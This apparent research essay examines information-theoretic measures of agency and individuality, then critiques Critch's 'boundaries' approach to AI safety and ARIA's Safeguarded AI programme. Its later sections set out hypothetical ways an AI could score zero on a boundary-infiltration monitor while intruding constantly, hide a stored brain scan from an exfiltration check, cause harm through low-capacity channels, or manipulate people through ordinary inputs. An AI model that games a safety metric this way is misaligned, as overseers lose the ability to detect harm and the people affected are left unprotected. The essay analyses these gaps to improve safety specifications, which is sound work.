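F = Σ q ln q − Σ q ln p.

Minimizing F is the same as maximizing −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln p. The first term is the entropy of q. The second is a constraint that plays the same role as the condition that the die average 4.5. Ramstead and colleagues infer that a model built on the free energy principle is the best possible one "given our state of knowledge", and call this "Jaynes optimality".

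The mathematics is right, but it proves less than they suggest. If we solve for q in the same way as for the die, q is proportional to p, so maximising entropy under this constraint just gives back the scientist's own probabilities for the outside, given the blanket and the inside. The result therefore depends on where p came from, and they concede that p largely determines the result when one models a real system. They also rely on Shore and Johnson's axioms to show that entropy is the only right quantity to maximise, but those axioms, as stated, allow a family of others.

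Their first reply deals fairly well with the charge that they mistake a description of inference for the real thing, but it doesn't address the charge about boundaries. The maximum-entropy principle starts from a list of variables and can't supply one, so it can't determine whether the hammer or the tendon belongs in the blanket. And if a blanket belongs to the best model given what we know, scientists who know different things can find different blankets. Ramstead and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that what modellers call systems reflects what modellers can observe. Elsewhere, though, they say that a thing whose states we couldn't separate from everything else would not exist. These views are hard to reconcile unless existence is also relative to what somebody knows.

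The dispute continued in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), which repeats the reply to the critics. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) is more practical and tries to find blankets from data. It uses Jaynes's principle of maximum caliber, which maximises the entropy of whole histories instead of single states, and it sorts objects into types by the statistics of their blankets. If different laboratories kept finding the same blankets in different kinds of recordings, that would be good evidence that the boundaries weren't just products of one model. A single recording can't provide such evidence, because the blanket could depend on which variables somebody chose to record.

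*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, gives Markov blankets a smaller role, as a way of redescribing how a system's parts depend on one another over time. It denies that having a blanket is enough to make something alive or an agent. On this theory, agency rests on organisational closure, which roughly means that a system's parts keep one another going. A cell's parts do this, unlike the hammer and the patient's spinal neurons.

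## Measures based on interventions and capacity

If a measure used only the transition probabilities, Ruth and Tom would get the same value, and we could more easily call it a property of the system. Researchers have tried to build such a measure in two ways. Some set the system's state themselves instead of observing which states occur. Others calculate the most information the system's mechanism could carry, whichever states occur.

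### Setting the state by hand

An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. A randomised drug trial does this by using a coin toss to decide who gets the drug. If doctors decided instead, they may give it to the sickest patients, and a difference in outcome could then come from the illness. The coin toss doesn't depend on how sick a patient is, so in a large enough trial any clear difference comes from the drug.

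Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, applies this idea to individuals. Write Ŝ for a system state that somebody has set from outside. Bourrat's measure is

Â = I(S';Ŝ),

the information that the setting gives about the system's next state. He prefers it to A* because he thinks an individual has to help cause its own future. If the environment rebuilds a thing at every step, the thing doesn't do that, however well its present state predicts its next one.

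Â is 0 when S copies a constant E, because nothing we do to S affects S'. It is 1 bit when E copies a constant S. Â therefore distinguishes two cases that had the same A*.

The intervention also settles two of the three disagreements between Ruth and Tom. Turning the bent coin over by hand doesn't affect the next toss and reveals nothing about the coin's bias, so both get 0 bits for the coin. If they agree to set the pointer to each of its eight positions equally often, both get 3 bits for the dial.

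Conditioning on other variables can't replace intervening. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) measures how well an observation and an action together predict an outcome, and splits the total using the chain rule, as Krakauer and colleagues do. It calls the information between action and outcome, given the observation, the agent's "active causal contribution". This label is correct only if nothing else connects the action to the outcome. People who have heard a forecast of rain take umbrellas, so umbrellas predict rain even among mornings that look equally cloudy. Handing out umbrellas at random would show that umbrellas don't cause rain.

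### Is Bourrat's measure the same as A?

Bourrat says that Â and A differ in general but are equivalent in the model used by Krakauer and colleagues. We can sometimes work out what an intervention would do without intervening, by conditioning on variables that block every other route connecting S and S'. In this model the present environment, E, blocks them all, so Bourrat conditions on E, which turns I(S';Ŝ) into I(S';S|E), or A.

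But the rule for working out the effect of an intervention gives probabilities, and it averages over E:

P(s' | Ŝ = s) = Σ P(s' | s, e) P(e),

with the sum over the environment's states e. Bourrat's definition takes the information from these averaged probabilities. A takes the information separately for each value of E and averages afterwards, and the order matters.

The stored bit is a counterexample if we treat its random key as E, so that S' is the exclusive-or of S and E. Averaging over E first gives Â = 0, which was Tom's answer, while A = 1 bit, which was Ruth's.

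LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) warn about the same trap in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. If an exclusive-or combines a bit with noise, flipping the bit always makes the output differ from that of an unflipped copy that receives the same noise. Yet someone who sees the output but doesn't know the noise learns nothing about whether the bit was flipped.

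The equivalence also fails in the other direction. When E copies a constant S, Â is 1 bit but A is 0. S and E always match in this case, so observations never show what S would do if they differed.

One could repair the claim by setting S while holding E fixed, which gives I(S';Ŝ|E). This quantity is 1 bit in both examples and 0 where S copies E. It is never less than Â, provided we set S without regard to E. Bourrat uses a similar quantity to judge whether a new level of individual has evolved, such as a many-celled organism from single cells. He asks for a score that hardly varies when we change the environment, because a group that holds together in only one environment still needs that environment as a scaffold. The exclusive-or passes this part of his test, with 1 bit in either environment, although its  is 0.

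### How often to set each state

In a footnote, Bourrat notes that his measure still requires a probability distribution over the interventions. Depending on what one wants to explain, one might set all states equally often, match their frequencies in the population, or set only states within a "normal" range.

The choice can change the result more than twentyfold. Suppose a genetic switch in a cell is either on or off, and keeps its position from one step to the next with probability 0.9. If we set it to each position half the time, the setting gives 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits about the next position. If we set it to "off" 99% of the time, the next position is "off" with probability

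0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892,

and the information is h(0.892) − h(0.1), or about 0.025 bits. The switch works in the same way in both cases.

If the switch is off in 99% of the cells in some population, the actual frequencies give 0.025. Bertschinger and colleagues used actual frequencies in their causal version of A*. That is sensible for measuring how much the switch's position contributes to differences between those cells a step later, but it brings back the question of which population to count. If the distribution expresses belief instead, an observer who knows that the switch is off gets 0.

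Integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, gives every possible earlier state the same probability. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, explain that a system is only ever in one state at a time, so the frequencies of its states are "extrinsic", available to an observer who keeps records but not to the system. This is a fair reason to avoid observed frequencies, but a weaker reason to use equal probabilities, since the system has no access to those either.

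Equal probabilities also depend on how finely we describe the states, as in the die example, where one person listed six faces and another listed "six" and "not six". If "off" covers 99 arrangements of the switch's molecules and "on" covers one, making the arrangements equally likely makes "off" 99% likely, and the result is 0.025 again.

Albantakis and colleagues choose the level of detail at which Φ, the theory's main quantity, is highest. Φ measures how far a system constrains itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The researchers simulated an agent that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others. Its network can be described as 7 elements or, on a time scale four times finer, as 72 logic gates. Φ is higher for the 7-element description, so it is the one to use under this rule. People who accept the rule will agree on the level of detail, but the rule is part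 of the theory and must itself be justified.

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Albantakis calculated many such measures for 97 simulated agents that had evolved to follow a marked path. The version of A based on their observed behavior hardly varied among agents with the same task. It was near zero when each turn signal had a fixed meaning, and about 1 bit when the meanings changed from trial to trial. The other version, based on setting all states equally often, varied considerably within each task because the agents had evolved different internal wiring. The two versions had a correlation of 0.70.

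This suggests that interventions reveal more about an agent's mechanism, while observations mostly reflect its task. But the comparison replaced the observed frequencies with equal ones at the same time as it replaced observation with intervention. Albantakis acknowledges that part of the rise in scores comes from the greater entropy of the equal frequencies.

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) traced individual moves of block-catching agents to the parts of the agents' networks that caused them. Internal parts had a larger share in the causes when agents had evolved with one sensor instead of two, which makes sense because those agents had to rely more on memory. When Albantakis included this share in the comparison of proposed autonomy measures, it didn't correlate with any of the others. There may well be several kinds of autonomy, in which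 case better interventions wouldn't reduce them to one number.

### The most a mechanism can carry

One can avoid choosing a distribution by considering all of them. The channel capacity of a mechanism is the largest mutual information it can carry under any distribution of inputs:

C = max I(S';Ŝ),

with the maximum over every distribution of Ŝ. For the genetic switch this is 0.531 bits, because an even split happens to be best when both positions are equally reliable.

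Equal frequencies can also give much less information than the capacity. Suppose only one of a lock's 100 combinations opens it. If someone tries them all equally often, the combination carries 0.081 bits about whether the lock opens. If they enter the correct combination half the time, it carries 1 bit, which is the capacity.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, measure how much control an agent has by its "empowerment", which is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what its sensor registers after the last of them. They point out that capacity depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on the inputs. For example, an agent on an open grid might sense its own position and, at each step, either stay put or move one cell in one of four directions. It can reach 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five, so its empowerment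 is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits for two steps and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.9 bits for five. These values don't depend on which way the agent usually goes or where anyone expects it to go.

Capacity therefore doesn't depend on beliefs about the inputs. Ruth may know that the genetic switch is off while Tom has no idea, but both calculate a capacity of 0.531. Myrvold's definition of entropy achieves something similar by considering every process an agent could carry out, regardless of which one anyone expects. Both require a list of permitted operations. Heating a cell to 500 degrees would have a large effect on its next state, but biologists wouldn't count that as evidence of individuality. Bourrat's "normal" range would exclude such heating, but someone has to choose that range.

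A high capacity may also have little to do with what a system usually does. In a population where 99% of the switches are off, most cells never use the 0.531 bits of capacity.

### What capacity leaves open

Empowerment still depends on which variables the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push. Five-step empowerment was 5.9 bits everywhere when the sensor didn't register the box, even though the agent could still push it. When the sensor registered the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.8 bits near the box, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. In a maze, it ranged from 1 to 2.3 bits for one step and from 4.5 to 6.4 bits for ten.

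An example in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) poses a bigger problem for the hope that interventions will find the right variables. Several walkers move randomly and independently. Their average position predicts its own next value and passes a test for "causal emergence". Researchers often take passing this test as a sign of mechanisms above the level of the parts, but this system has none.

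Intervening doesn't help here, because if we move every walker to the right, their average position will tend to be further right at the next step too. Bourrat's measure and channel capacity would therefore both give a positive score to the average of independent walkers. Bourrat concedes a related limit, that his measure alone can't distinguish an individual from part of one, such as a tissue or half an organism.

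Recent proposals handle the choice of variables in different ways. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) scores AI agents on four kinds of autonomy, including how far they form beliefs independently of the people who supervise them. It defines every score relative to a stated causal model of the agents and people, so anyone who accepts the model can check the result. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) argues that its measure of agency, unlike empowerment and free energy, explicitly separates the system from the world, but one still has to decide which signals count as the system's own actions.

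To calculate capacity, we also have to take the transition probabilities as given. The 0.9 for the genetic switch might describe pure chance, if nothing in the cell or its surroundings determines when the switch flips. Or a chemical signal might arrive at a tenth of the steps and always flip the switch. Someone who records the signal can then work out the next setting exactly, and finds a capacity of 1 bit. Or perhaps 90% of the cells always keep their setting and 10% always reverse it. The capacity is then 1 bit if we test one cell repeatedly, and 0.531 bits if we pick a new cell for each test.

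So Ruth and Tom can still disagree, this time about the mechanism. If the laws of nature were deterministic, all the transition probabilities would be 0 or 1 once E included every relevant cause. Any value in between would be either the frequency of unrecorded causes or a measure of somebody's ignorance of them. If the 0.531 is a frequency, it doesn't depend on belief, because anyone who sets the switch many times in the same population without recording the signal will get about the same figure. It still depends on the description, since recording the signal changes it.

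### Information that keeps a system going

A mechanism can carry a lot of information and use it badly. LuValle and colleagues simulated a controller that had to match an unpredictable bit, using a sensor, a memory and an actuator with error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%. It succeeded 78.8% of the time. A second controller did the opposite of what its memory indicated and succeeded only 21.2% of the time, although each of its links carried exactly as much information. LuValle and colleagues also prove that the task requires some information. Their formula implies that a controller with a 78.8% success rate needs at least 0.25 bits across each link.

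In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to count only the information that helps a system survive. They scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system does worse. For example, moving rocks between fields hardly affects how fast they crumble, but birds that have hidden food are more likely to starve if they are moved to random places, so their memories contain meaningful information.

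In a worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from one place away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That leaves 1.37 bits of meaningful information, and scrambling the rest wouldn't harm the agent. If the agent moved away from food instead, its information would make it worse off.

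Kolchinsky and Wolpert call their definition "intrinsic". They object to theories in which a scientist assigns the system a goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Instead of a goal, they use viability, which they define as the negative Shannon entropy of the system's state at a later time. They do so because only a minute share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system whose state could be almost anything is probably dead.

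This again raises the question of whose probabilities the entropy uses. As with A*, an observer who already knows the present state gets 0 bits, even though the agent survives only because it is right about the food. Someone who knew the exact microstate of a dead bird would likewise assign it zero entropy, and so the highest possible viability. On the epistemic reading, the definition therefore needs an observer with limited knowledge of the system.

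The frequentist reading suits the measure better. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe distributions over rocks, hurricanes and birds. On this reading, the 1.37 bits are a property of a population of agents and food locations, and anyone who counts them will get the same result. But if the food were in the middle three places 90% of the time and at each end 5% of the time, an agent that works in exactly the same way would have a figure of 0.57 bits.

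Part of viability fits the physical reading. In the simulation, an agent that goes too long without food enters a "death" macrostate with very high entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert include the entropy inside each macrostate in their calculation. Scrambling all the agent's information lowers its viability by 22.1 bits. The agent has too few positions, targets and levels of hunger to explain a drop that large, so most of it must come from the size of the death macrostate, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. However, the agent's chance of entering that macrostate depends on how often the food is in each place.

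One could count survivors instead of using entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider using the probability that a system is in a viable state, but note that nobody can list all the viable states of a bacterium. A biologist can see which bacteria are still alive without such a list, and counting them is much easier than measuring their entropy. LuValle and colleagues suggest such an experiment, which would compare survival with a channel intact and with it disrupted.

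The definition is therefore only partly intrinsic. It doesn't need anyone to assign the system a goal, and scrambling tests what the system's information does for it. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the viability function. They also describe the boundary, the time scale and the starting distribution as "subjective" choices, and suggest making them more objective by choosing the values that maximise a measure such as the viability that the information provides.

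For the starting distribution, this works much like capacity, in that it finds the circumstances in which a system would benefit most from its information, whatever anyone believes about its actual circumstances. For the boundary, it avoids one problem with A*, because the whole world has no environment to have information about and so can't score highest. But two agents in separate worlds, counted as a single system, gain 44.2 bits of viability from their information, twice as much as one agent. Dividing by the information held gives about 9.5 for both the pair and the single agent, which removes the advantage of size. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of these quantities to maximise.

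## Can observer-relative boundaries protect people from AI systems?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist decide where a system ends. Some AI safety researchers want to build rules on such boundaries, defining "safe" partly as respecting the boundaries of people and other living things. A bad choice of boundary could then get somebody hurt. The approach is appealing partly because it wouldn't require a complete account of what people value, which nobody has written down.

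### Critch's definition

The AI researcher Andrew Critch formalized the idea mathematically in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the world at each time step into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of a living system, which for a person includes organs and thoughts. The boundary around them has an active part, A, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part, P, which the outside mostly controls. Speech and movement belong to A, while P includes whatever reaches the eyes and ears. The environment, E, is everything else.

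With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only by way of P, and the inside affects the environment only by way of A. Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short of this with two conditional mutual informations. Using a prime for the next step, they are

infiltration = I(V',A';E|V,A,P)

exfiltration = I(P',E';V|A,P,E).

Infiltration is how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the person's next inner state and next action, when the person's whole present state is already known. It is the nC of Krakauer and colleagues with the passive boundary's next state left out, because the passive boundary's function is to take in information. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Light that enters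 the eye and then affects the brain passes through the boundary in the normal way, whereas reading someone's mind directly would be exfiltration.

Critch also relates infiltration to decision rules, by which he means any rule that predicts V' and A' from V, A and P alone. Such a rule can be perfect only if infiltration is zero. If we measure a rule's error by the extra bits needed to describe what the person really does, the best possible rule has an average error equal to the infiltration.

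These values are for a single step, and Critch leaves open how to combine them over time. He mentions the average and the maximum. If one step in a million has an intrusion of 1 bit and the rest have none, the maximum is 1 bit and the average is a millionth of a bit. The average seems a poor choice for a safety rule because a murder takes very few steps.

Both formulas also need a probability distribution over world histories. Critch builds one from a starting distribution and a table of transition probabilities, but he doesn't say where the starting distribution comes from. This matters because he hopes boundaries will have an "intersubjectively verifiable" meaning, so that parties with very different values could agree on whether somebody had crossed one. He reasons that anyone can understand mutual information and causation. That is plausible, but Ruth and Tom both understood mutual information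 and still disagreed.

### davidad's aims

The proposal's best-known supporter was David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad. In 2022 he conjectured that people could find a set of understandable features of possible futures that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if an AI kept them all near zero. He was optimistic largely because of the work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Dalrymple calling "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite target for an advanced AI, one he thought much less ambitious than "human values".

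Lakin later published an exchange with Dalrymple, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). Dalrymple said he wanted to use boundaries to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. He agreed with Lakin that boundaries would cover a lot of safety but not all of it. Clean air and water, for example, would need their own rules. His plan would also protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside the boundary, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside it.

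### What became of the work

The idea attracted some interest in 2024. Lakin reported a $40,000 grant from the blogger Scott Alexander for boundary projects, and there were two workshops. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, started a programme under Dalrymple that now has £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only if someone had proved, in a mathematical model of the world, that the AI would stay within agreed limits. Its example of a limit doesn't mention boundaries, but requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing.

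The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less point in paying a team to develop special ones for the gatekeeper. Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. A new thesis by Ammann, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026), keeps the comparison with an AI that does nothing, but it doesn't mention Critch's boundaries.

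Dalrymple himself had moved further by July 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes his aim as designing AIs to cultivate wisdom and an ever-wider scope of care. ARIA attributes the pivot to the speed of AI progress and doesn't mention any flaw in the mathematics of boundaries, so I wouldn't read the change as a refutation.

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Gunnar Zarncke, 2025) is the most concrete recent attempt to find boundaries in data. Its program takes unlabelled recordings of many variables and groups those that share a lot of information. It then tests whether each group has a boundary that leaves almost no mutual information between its inside and its outside. If the test fails, the program repeats these steps with fewer groups. Once the test succeeds, the program sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

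Zarncke tried this on simple simulated agents. Agents that shared resources soon merged into one. Several solar panels that responded to the sun in the same way also counted as a single agent, which Zarncke found counterintuitive at first but came to accept. Merging is a serious problem for protecting people, because somebody who talks to an AI assistant all day might merge with it, and then nothing the assistant did to that person would cross a boundary. Zarncke also points out that the method needs data from inside the agents, and nobody can record the inside of a human in enough detail.

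Testing a boundary is hard even in a simulation, where one can record everything. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) studies spots that grow and divide in a simulated chemical reaction. It treats the net flow of the two chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket, and tests whether the inside and outside still share information given this flow. The method for estimating mutual information gets much less accurate as the number of variables rises, so the paper applies it to summaries of the inside and outside rather than to the full simulation. In this test, summaries can hide shared information but can't create it, so a positive result proves a leak, but a zero doesn't prove that the boundary holds. With Critch's formula, even a positive result could mislead, because the formula also conditions on the inside, and a crude summary of the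 inside can make the environment look informative when it isn't.

### Sovereign from whose perspective?

In his exchange with Lakin, Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in an AI's model of the world, and then defining a cooperative game in which those humans are players. They would remain players even if the AI could predict them so well that it would more naturally model them as "NPCs", the computer-controlled characters in a video game. He added that he hadn't thought much about this direction.

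Lakin replied that someone else is "only sovereign from your perspective" as long as you don't know what is going on inside them. If you had a detailed scan of their brain and could simulate it, you would no longer see them as sovereign, and the boundary abstraction would no longer hold.

In Critch's formulas, exfiltration can't be larger than the uncertainty about V that remains once A, P and E are known. If an AI stores a perfect, constantly updated scan of someone's brain, the scan is part of E, so nothing about V remains uncertain and exfiltration is zero, even though making the scan would have registered as exfiltration. The result is the same whoever does the calculation, so an outside auditor wouldn't detect the stored scan this way either.

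Dalrymple's suggestion avoids the problem because it is a rule about who gets to choose. A chess program that can predict its opponent's next move still has to wait for the opponent to make it, so being predictable doesn't stop someone from being a player. But someone still has to identify the players, and if an AI does this with a measure that depends on its own ignorance, it could fail to count the people it understands best.

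A commenter on the forum LessWrong had a related difficulty applying Critch's definition to Lenia, a simulated world in which blob-like patterns glide while keeping their shape. A glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive mishaps such as being hit by a bullet. But infiltration depends on which histories one includes and how probable one makes them. If every history contains a lone glider in an empty world, so little happens that infiltration will probably be low for many ways of dividing up that world, including silly ones. Adding bullets and other patterns rules out the silly divisions, but adding histories in which everything decays into noise would rule out the glider as well. The commenter thought the choice of histories was quite subjective.

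The comment's proposed answer is to base the distribution on stable mechanisms in the world. If there is a gun that fires in random directions, histories with bullets belong in the distribution. Histories in which everything turns into noise don't belong if no mechanism could bring about the precise conditions they require. Each object type in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* is similarly specific to an environment.

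Mechanisms narrow the choice of boundaries and give people something to investigate when they disagree, but an AI can also be a stable mechanism.

### An intrusion that scores zero

Suppose a person's inner state is a single bit, V, and the boundary never changes, so A and P carry no information. An outside bit, E, gets past the boundary. V flips when E is 1 and otherwise stays the same. An AI controls E and sets it to 1 at every step.

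An overseer who knows how E affects V but knows nothing about the AI's habits treats E as a fair bit. For this overseer, V' is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever V is, and infiltration is

I(V';E|V) = H(V'|V) − H(V'|V,E) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The AI knows that E is always 1, so it knows that V' will be the opposite of V. It gets

H(V'|V) − H(V'|V,E) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

By its own beliefs the AI never crosses the boundary, although it changes the person's inner state at every step.

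The AI isn't mistaken about anything. Earlier, Tom's figure for the coins was worthless because somebody had misled him, but here the overseer has the wrong probabilities and gets the more useful answer. An overseer who discovers the AI's habit will be better informed but will get the less useful answer, 0, as the AI does. A frequentist with a complete record will also get 0, because the stable mechanisms of this world, which include the AI, produce only histories in which E is 1.

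In Critch's terms, "flip the bit at every step" is now a perfect decision rule for the person. This rule predicts everything from V alone, so the formula counts the AI's interference as the person's own decisions. A* had the same sort of flaw, because it counted a bit that a system had copied from its environment as the system's own.

If the AI instead intrudes at random on a fraction q of the steps, infiltration is h(q).

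| Share of steps with an intrusion | Infiltration, in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Half | 1 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.08 |
| All | 0 |

Fining an AI for infiltration measured this way would backfire. Say that each intrusion is worth b to the AI and each bit of infiltration costs it λ. On average it gains

bq − λh(q)

per step. At q = 1 this equals b, and every smaller q gives less, however large the fine. The AI does best by intruding all the time.

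Zarncke ran into a harmless version of this. His program tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed during a recording, because variables can share information only if they vary.

### Putting the distribution in the rules

The simplest fix is to write a reference distribution into the safety specification, much as physicists agreed on a standard observer. The AI's own certainty then doesn't affect its score.

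The overseer's fair bit would be a bad reference, though. It gives 1 bit whether the AI always intrudes or never does, because it describes how E affects V and ignores what the AI actually did. A better reference describes the person's life without the AI, and charges the AI for each step it takes. Suppose that without the AI, E would be 1 on one step in a hundred. We can score each step by

log₂ [P(v'|v,e)/P(v'|v)],

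where the top is the probability of what happened to the inner bit given E, and the bottom is its probability under the reference when one doesn't know E. Setting E to 1 costs log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, every time. Leaving the person alone costs 0.014. The average over the reference distribution is still h(0.01), so this is Critch's infiltration taken one step at a time, and being predictable no longer helps the AI.

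The drawback is that somebody has to choose the reference and defend it. If E would have been 1 on only one step in a thousand, an intrusion counts as 10 bits instead of 6.6. More seriously, anything new is improbable under a description of life without AI, so a harmless new influence could count as much as a harmful one. The reference also goes out of date as people's lives change. Dalrymple similarly wanted teams of humans to audit the world models in his programme, because every proof would depend on them. Auditing the reference would make the choice public but wouldn't guarantee that it was correct.

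### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A second approach is to change E and see what happens to V. The inner bit stays the same when somebody holds E at 0 and flips when they hold it at 1. The AI and the overseer will agree on that, whatever either of them expected E to be.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use interventions to find the agents in the first place. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and there is cheese in the right one 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability

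0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues have an algorithm that works back from such experiments to a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are goals. The LessWrong commenter recommended this kind of method for boundaries, and Lakin has suggested that an AI might use it to find the people it must respect.

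I think adaptation would be a risky test for who deserves protection, because somebody in a coma doesn't adapt to anything. The test also depends on what counts as part of the system. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep doing the same thing if the heater started cooling the room, but a thermostat together with its designers is one. They also assume there is a well-specified way to measure and set every variable. That is reasonable for a simulated mouse, but an AI that experimented on people's thoughts to locate their boundaries would be doing what the boundaries are supposed to prevent.

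Calculating the effect of an intervention in a causal model avoids the need to experiment on people. ARIA's specification does this by comparing what the AI does with what would have happened had it done nothing. In the example, doing nothing means leaving E at 0, and the inner bit would then have stayed the same at each step. The AI's effect shows up even when its behavior is predictable, because the comparison is between two actions, not two states of knowledge.

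This comparison seems to me the best of the remedies, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. Suppose an AI runs a patient's ventilator and switches it off. If doing nothing means that the AI stops sending commands, the patient might die anyway, so switching off the ventilator doesn't count as harm under the rule. If it means that nobody ever installed the AI, a nurse would have been running the ventilator, so switching it off counts as killing the patient. The specification has to state when the alternative history begins.

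### Limiting the worst case

A cautious overseer could avoid guessing how often E will be 1 by using the largest infiltration under any distribution of E. In the example this is 1 bit, the channel capacity, and the AI can't reduce it by being predictable. Dalrymple and Ammann both want their models to allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Dalrymple's version of the guarantee has to hold for every starting condition in an infinite family, however likely anyone thinks each one is. Someone still has to decide which conditions are plausible enough to include.

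Channel capacity has two drawbacks as a safety limit. It measures what could get through, so it is the same whether or not an AI leaves E alone. And the only way to meet a strict limit is to close the channel, which is impossible for a living person. Viruses get in through the air, and Zarncke remarks that all real boundaries leak.

The other drawback is that an AI can do a lot of damage through a channel with little capacity. Suppose an AI can press a button that kills a person with probability 1% each time, and that nothing else threatens this person. The channel from the button to the person's survival at each step has a capacity of only about 0.005 bits. But if the AI presses the button a hundred times, the person has a 63% chance of dying. A limit of 0.01 bits per step would allow this, but a limit on the probability of harm would catch it.

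### Limiting what the AI can do

One can also restrict what the AI is able to do, instead of measuring information. The computer scientist Mark Miller has worked on a way of building secure software in which a program can read or change something only if it holds explicit permission. Lakin's compilation applies this to people by splitting a person's boundary into things that only they can observe and things that only they can control. In the example, an AI with no permission to change E can't flip the bit, whatever it or anybody else believes.

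This is the counterpart of defining entropy by the operations an agent can perform, and it has the same weakness. The chemists' list of operations became incomplete when somebody discovered whifnium. Similarly, an AI that invents a new tool, or persuades a person to act for it, may be able to change E in a way nobody has listed.

The specification has to list what the AI *may* do, and engineers then have to check that list against what the AI can do. If a person's boundary were instead the limit of what an AI can affect, it would shrink as the AI became more capable, and nobody would be protected from a sufficiently powerful AI. This is Lakin's worry about brain scans, with power in place of knowledge.

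A specification could combine these remedies by naming its causal model, comparing each action with a stated alternative, requiring a low probability of harm under every condition in a family, and restricting the AI's tools. The result would still depend on the choice of variables, family and alternative, but people could inspect those choices beforehand, and the AI couldn't change its score by knowing more. Most of this is already in ARIA's two theses, which don't use Critch's boundaries. Boundaries could add a definition of "harmed", which modellers otherwise have to supply for Dalrymple's formula.

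### Harm without a crossing

Whether boundaries could supply a good definition of harm is a separate question. Even if everyone agreed on one distribution and it was correct, an AI could still hurt people without infiltrating their boundaries.

Critch's formula conditions on P, so anything that enters through the eyes and ears counts as legitimate input. A lie that ruins someone's life has an infiltration of zero if the victim hears it in the ordinary way. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* pointed out that it doesn't help much to know you can only be hijacked through legitimate inputs. The commenter thought the only responsible response to a superintelligent environment that didn't filter its messages for safety might be to stop taking input for a very long time. An AI could also harm someone's children and keep that person from ever finding out.

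In a comment on the compilation, a reader describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. Everyone dies, though the AI has arguably respected their boundaries throughout. Lakin answers that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a violation. This answer applies only if the AI made a promise. It also uses an idea of a boundary that differs greatly from mutual information, since nothing in Critch's formulas represents a promise.

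Crossing a boundary can also be harmless. Dalrymple's example is a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon, even though the patient had asked for the operation. Dalrymple hoped that Critch could work out "boundary protocols" that would allow for consent, but in 2024 he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

Critch had partly addressed this with the example of two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He doesn't count the exchange as a violation if each organism opens its membrane according to its own decision rule. The surgeon passes this test if the decision to have the operation was really the patient's own. But an AI that talked the patient into an unnecessary operation would pass too, because the patient would only have heard its arguments and then agreed according to their own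 decision rule.
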